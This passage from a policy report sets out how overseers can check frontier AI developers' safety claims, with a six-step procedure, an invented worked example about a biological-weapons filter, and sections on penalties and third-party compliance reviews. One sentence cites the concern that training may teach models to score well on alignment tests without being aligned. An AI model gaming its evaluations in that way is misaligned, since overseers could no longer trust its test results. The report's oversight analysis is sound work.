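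## How should an overseer combine the evidence, and what if it conflicts?

An overseer who has gathered outside tests, inside reviews, public records and regulators' replies still has to decide what to rely on. The six-step procedure below checks a safety document one claim at a time. Auditors and intelligence analysts already use most of the steps separately, but no overseer is known to have applied all six to a developer's document.

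| Step | What the overseer does | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the document | Writes down each checkable claim, with the model's version and the date | Existing practice: METR split Anthropic's sabotage report into 15 claims |
| 2. Rank the claims | Starts with those that would do most harm if false | Existing practice: auditors want more evidence where the risk is higher |
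| 3. Trace the evidence | Finds out who first observed each fact and who has handled it since | Existing practice in auditing and intelligence |
| 4. Count shared origins once | Treats everything from one experiment, log or witness as one source | A synthesis of Bayes' rule and the lesson of Curveball |
| 5. Reach a verdict | Marks the claim supported, contradicted or unverified | A new proposal, loosely based on auditors' right to withhold an opinion |
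| 6. Set an expiry condition | States which events or date will end the verdict | Proposed for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues |

How sure the overseer needs to be that a claim is true depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. We write *H* for the harm from relying on a false claim, *B* for the harm from refusing to rely on a true one, and *p* for the probability that the claim is true. Relying on the claim is better when (1 − *p*) × *H* is less than *p* × *B*, so *p* has to be above *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the overseer needs to be more than 50% sure. If relying on a false claim would do nine times as much harm as refusing to rely on a true one, the overseer needs to be more than 90% sure.

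The overseer marks a claim "supported" if it clears that bar and some of the evidence comes from outside the developer. It marks a claim "contradicted" if independent evidence makes the claim more likely false than true. Every other claim is "unverified", even if the overseer finds it plausible.

An overseer who traces the evidence to its sources will often find that less of it is independent than it first appeared. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that developers ran 68% of them. The same few outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. A shared funder could push two tests towards the same conclusion, though it doesn't make them repeat each other, as shared faulty software can.

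Verdicts need an expiry condition because models and safeguards change often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop holding. Auditors would review slow-changing things like governance periodically, look again after a new release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing things automatically. A verdict on a filter might lapse when the developer changes the model or the filter, when someone reports a way around the filter, or after 90 days. The developer would have to announce its changes, and the overseer could send a few standard prompts each day to detect any it fails to announce.

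### Which claims anyone can settle

| Kind of claim | Outside test | Inside reviewer | Public records | Another regulator | Can these channels settle it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured result | Can repeat it on the same version | Can check the logs | Rarely help | Helps if it ran its own test | Yes, for the version tested |
| Description of a procedure | Rarely helps | Can read logs and interview staff | Can help if a court or whistleblower releases messages | Helps if it inspected the company | Usually, with access to original logs |
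| Safeguard in place | Can find failures | Can check where the safeguard is switched on | Can reveal failures | Helps if it ran its own test | A failure, yes; that it always works, **no** |
| Judgement of overall risk | Can test some of the assumptions | Can assess the argument | Can rule out only frequent harm | Usually has similar evidence | **No** |
| Promise | Can test a promised change to the model | Can see whether staff did what the company promised | Can prove the original wording | May hold relevant filings | Only if the promise names an action and a deadline; otherwise **no** |

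Better access would help with only some of these gaps. The Future of Life Institute found that developers' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and don't make clear who has authority to decide. If a framework doesn't define a threshold, an overseer can't establish that a model has crossed it, even with perfect measurements. For overall risk, Cotra adds that good scores on alignment tests are hard to interpret because training may simply have taught the model to do well on them.

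An overseer can still check parts of a risk rating, such as whether novices do better with the model or whether a filter is on. However many parts pass, the overseer should keep the rating as a whole marked unverified.

### When sources disagree

Sources that seem to conflict have often measured different things, as OpenAI and Epoch AI did with o3. Before asking who is wrong, an overseer should check whether both sources examined the same model version, on the same date and under the same conditions. These conditions include the software, budget, safeguards and how prompts reached the model. The sources may also have used different definitions, for example of an "incident".

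If those checks don't resolve the conflict, the overseer should look for new evidence, as paragraph .29 of AS 1105 requires of auditors. The most useful evidence would differ depending on which explanation is true. Suppose a laboratory reports that a filter held, but a user publishes a transcript in which it failed. The user may have faked the transcript, or the public product may lack the filter. Testing the public product would help show which is true, whereas another test on the developer's own test server would probably pass in either case.

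Averaging makes sense only when the sources measured the same thing and differ by chance. If a model answers 4% of one laboratory's 500 harmful prompts and 6% of another's 500 similar ones, the difference could easily be chance, and the overseer can pool the results at 5%. If the results are 0% and 60%, the average of 30% probably doesn't describe any product that people use. Tests that found no failure also can't cancel out a real failure found by another test.

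### A worked decision

In this invented example, a university is considering buying a model for its staff and students. The developer says its filter blocks help with biological weapons. The university has four pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Origin | Initial weight |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's statement in its system card | The developer's own tests in September | Weak support |
| An outside laboratory's report that it couldn't get past the filter | Two weeks of its own attacks, sent to the developer's test server | Good support, for that server |
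| An inside reviewer's statement that the evidence is "adequate", with the details withheld | The developer's logs and the laboratory's report | Almost nothing new |
| A transcript, published in November, in which the model gives dangerous help | A user of a tutoring app that another company built on the model | Strong evidence against the claim, if genuine |

Even after accounting for how few of its own people would try to misuse the model, the university estimates that relying on a broken filter would be nine times as bad as doing without the model. It therefore needs to be 90% sure that the filter works.

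Before November, it was close to that. With the probabilities from the earlier examples, the developer's word and the laboratory's pass raise an even chance to 88%. The reviewer had mostly read the same logs and the same laboratory report, so the university doesn't count the reviewer's approval as further evidence, and the probability stays below 90%.

Because of the transcript, the university splits the claim in two. The first part is that the filter is on wherever people use the model, and the second is that the filter is hard to get past when it is on. The laboratory tested only the second part. The university then checks the transcript, and the app's maker finds the exchange in its logs. The version is the one the laboratory tested.

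The university also asks the inside reviewer whether the filter has changed since September and whether the review covered every route to the model. Neither answer requires secret evidence. The reviewer replies that the filter hasn't changed but that the review covered only the developer's own accounts. The most likely explanation is now that the app reaches the model by a route without the filter.

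To test this, the university hires a second laboratory without telling the developer. The laboratory uses its own methods and ordinary accounts. It first tries 200 prompts that the filter is known to block. The filter blocks all 200 on the kind of account the university would buy, but none through the tutoring app. The laboratory then spends two weeks attacking the filter on ordinary accounts and can't get past it.

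| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The filter is on wherever people use the model | Contradicted | It was off in the tutoring app |
| The filter is on for the accounts the university would buy | Supported | It blocked all 200 prompts |
| The filter is hard to get past | Supported, at 95% | Two independent laboratories failed to beat it |
| The overall risk of biological misuse is low | Unverified | No current channel can settle it |

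The university gets 95% by starting at even odds and multiplying by 4.5 for each laboratory, which gives odds of about 20 to 1. It doesn't count the developer's statement, because the developer evidently didn't know that an app was bypassing its filter. If there had been a 50% chance that the second laboratory's test repeated the first, the result would have been only 88%, and the university should have looked for more evidence.

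The university buys the ordinary accounts and bars staff from using the model through other companies' apps. Its verdict lapses after 90 days, or sooner if the developer changes the model or filter or anyone reports a way around the filter. It also tells the regulator, since the app's other users are still exposed. Averaging the early evidence would not have led to these decisions. Averaging 88% from the developer's side with, say, 10% from the transcript gives 49%, which is wrong for both routes.

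The university was lucky that the inside reviewer could answer its questions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that announcing only that an assessment took place tells outsiders nothing about what it found. It discusses terms that would let developers remove sensitive details but not findings that are just unfavourable. A reviewer's approval deserves more weight under such terms than if the developer could have deleted any criticism.

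An overseer can ask about those terms even when the evidence is secret. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for full editorial control for evaluators, no payment that depends on their findings, and openness about their access. The review's AI Assurance Level would also show how much the reviewer took on trust. If the reviewer can't disclose even these things, an overseer should give the approval almost no weight.

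### What to do with unverified claims

Many claims will stay unverified, so an overseer needs a default way to treat them. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 100 unverified reassurances are true.

| Default | Result for the 100 claims | Likely effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept them | The overseer relies on 20 false claims | Little reason to let anyone check |
| Discount them | The overseer relies on a claim only where 80% is sure enough | More reason to allow checks on the claims that matter most |
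| Treat them as false | The overseer rejects 80 true claims | Strong reason to allow checks, or to say less |

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by someone who works with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. Treating unverified reassurances as false would put the burden back on them. Drug regulators similarly require a manufacturer to show that a medicine works before selling it. But no developer can currently prove that its overall risk is low, so applying the rule to that claim would in effect ban the most capable models. There may be good arguments for a ban, but an overseer should make them openly. The rule also shouldn't apply to admissions, since it would be perverse to disbelieve a developer's unverified statement that its safeguard had failed.

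Discounting seems the best general default. An overseer who is 80% sure of a claim can rely on it for a decision that requires 50% confidence but not for one that requires 90%. Discounting therefore works like accepting the claim when the stakes are low and like rejecting it when they are high. The one exception should be when a developer could let someone check an important claim but refuses without a good reason. The overseer should then act as if the claim were false.

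### Whether companies fix what evaluators find

Even a well-supported finding makes a model safer only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, looked for evidence that they do. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

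| What the study counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met criteria for significant risk, set in advance | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public company response | 154 (86%) |
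| Adverse findings with documented uptake in policy | 40 of 211 (19%), only one of them binding |

A response counted only if the company made a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the change publicly and explicitly attribute it. A general statement about safety wouldn't count, and neither would a quiet fix.

That definition makes responses easier to verify, but it excludes fixes that companies didn't publicly credit to a finding. Of the 179 findings, 25 (14%) had a qualifying response, and the other 86% may include problems that companies fixed without saying so. If companies publicly credited three in ten of their fixes, those 25 would imply about 83 fixes, or 46% of the findings. Companies may keep quiet to avoid helping attackers or admitting legal liability. Public evidence also can't show what evaluators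 reported privately, and a documented fix may not have worked.

The Belfer Center study concludes only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond. It recommends formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up, inspired by oversight of industries such as food, drugs and finance. Casper also co-wrote the paper by Brundage and colleagues, so the two calls for stronger outside checks are not fully independent.

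Before accepting that a company has fixed a published fault, an overseer should ask which version contains the fix and whether the original evaluator has retested it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that developers could publish a response stating which recommendations they will adopt, by when, and who is responsible. The overseer could then check whether the developer kept those commitments.

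### Making false statements unprofitable

Penalties give developers a reason to be truthful only if they are large enough and likely enough. For a company that cares only about money, the condition is:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false statement

The chance of detection has to include the chance of proving the case, since a suspicion that never leads to a penalty does the company little harm.

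Suppose a false statement lets a developer release a model early and make an extra $50 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation couldn't outweigh that gain even if detection were certain. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million. The maximum fine would outweigh the gain, on average, if the chance of detection were above one in six.

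An overseer could get close to that with random checks. If it rechecked 20% of important claims, as the researchers did with pollution readings in Gujarat, and each recheck caught 80% of false claims, the chance of detection would be 16%. The expected fine would be $48 million, slightly less than the $50 million profit. Checking 25% of claims would raise it to $60 million. If the developer also had to hand back the profit when caught, the chance of detection would need to be only about 14%.

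These figures leave out lost customers and damaged reputations, which may worry a company more than a fine. The condition also doesn't cover honest mistakes. To reduce those, an overseer could penalise companies for making claims without adequate checks and treat them more leniently when they report their own errors.

Developers must not be able to choose which claims outsiders check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, accepts that outsiders can help confirm safety claims, but its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members arrange such assessments "where appropriate". A developer that decides when an assessment is appropriate could leave outsiders almost no chance of detecting the claims it knows to be weak.

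### Third-party compliance reviews

One way to raise the chance of detection is to have an outsider regularly check whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. It distinguishes a compliance review from an adequacy review, which asks whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risk. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass every compliance review.

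According to the paper, reviews are likely to improve compliance, partly because people tend to work more carefully when they know an auditor is coming. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior managers. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning such reviews. The paper offers three versions of the review.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
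|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm and experts in the relevant fields |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also day-to-day operations and technical systems |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
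| If the company isn't complying | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |

The minimalist version would be almost useless to an overseer, who would learn that a review had happened but not whether the company passed. It could even do harm if people mistook the announcement for a pass. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

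Accounting firms have experience with compliance reviews but little with frontier AI, while firms like METR and Apollo Research know frontier AI but have little experience with compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining them, though it may then be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. They also acknowledge that reviewers want to keep large clients. Hiring a well-known firm doesn't guarantee a reliable review either, since EY, one of the Big Four accounting firms, audited Wirecard for years without uncovering its fraud.

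Vague promises would be hard for any reviewer to check. The paper recommends replacing phrases like "may also solicit external expert input" with conditions that trigger a definite action. If the wording is too vague to judge, a reviewer could report that it can't determine compliance, which would leave the claim unverified. Staff may also withhold information because they fear retaliation or would gain financially from a release. Anonymous surveys, private interviews and whistleblower protection would help.

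The more thorough versions would happen every 12 months. That is too infrequent on its own because a framework can change several times in a year, as Anthropic's did in 2026. An annual review would be more useful if a major incident or a change to the framework also triggered a shorter one.

Developers have recently promised something similar. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors, form internal teams to monitor safety and publish timetables for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for those controls in place, so an auditor could start work before there is a standard to check against. They also aim to have independent board committees meet by that date to review compliance. The pledges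 are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. An overseer can soon check whether the companies have hired auditors, but that alone is not yet evidence that any model is safe.

### Cost, delay, secrecy and too few evaluators

Checking every sentence of a system card would be far too expensive, so the procedure ranks claims before checking them. Some tests, like AISI's Zero Energy network, take months to build but cost little to run. Several overseers could share the cost of building one, as long as they counted its results as a single source. For compliance reviews, Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies save time by appointing a liaison and first fixing obvious problems in an internal review. They acknowledge that the cost may still be too high for small developers.

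Delay is a more serious objection because rushed tests are weaker. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access and information, which can make their work less rigorous. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Suppose a laboratory misses 20% of broken safeguards when it has two weeks but 50% when it has two days. A pass after two days would multiply the odds that the safeguard works by only 1.8, compared with 4.5 after two weeks. An overseer could avoid holding everything up by relying provisionally on claims that would do little harm if false. For claims that would be most dangerous if false, it could limit access to the model to a small group of users until the tests are finished.

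Companies are right to worry about leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But this is mainly a reason to control reviewers' access. A company can record every file reviewers open, restrict each person to certain material, and keep the most sensitive documents in a secure room. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), by the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on 39 experts, including some from AI developers, to set out the risks of different types of access and ways to reduce them. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, though the public would still have to trust whoever read the full version.

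The shortage of evaluators is the hardest of these problems to solve quickly. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have also attacked some existing evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded a lot of work on AI risk. An overseer that ruled out everyone with ties to that movement or to a developer might have hardly anyone left to ask. It would do better to consider in which direction a tie is likely to bias the evaluator. If an evaluator's background makes it more inclined to see danger, its reassurances deserve extra weight and its warnings somewhat less. The opposite is true of an evaluator that depends on a developer's money.
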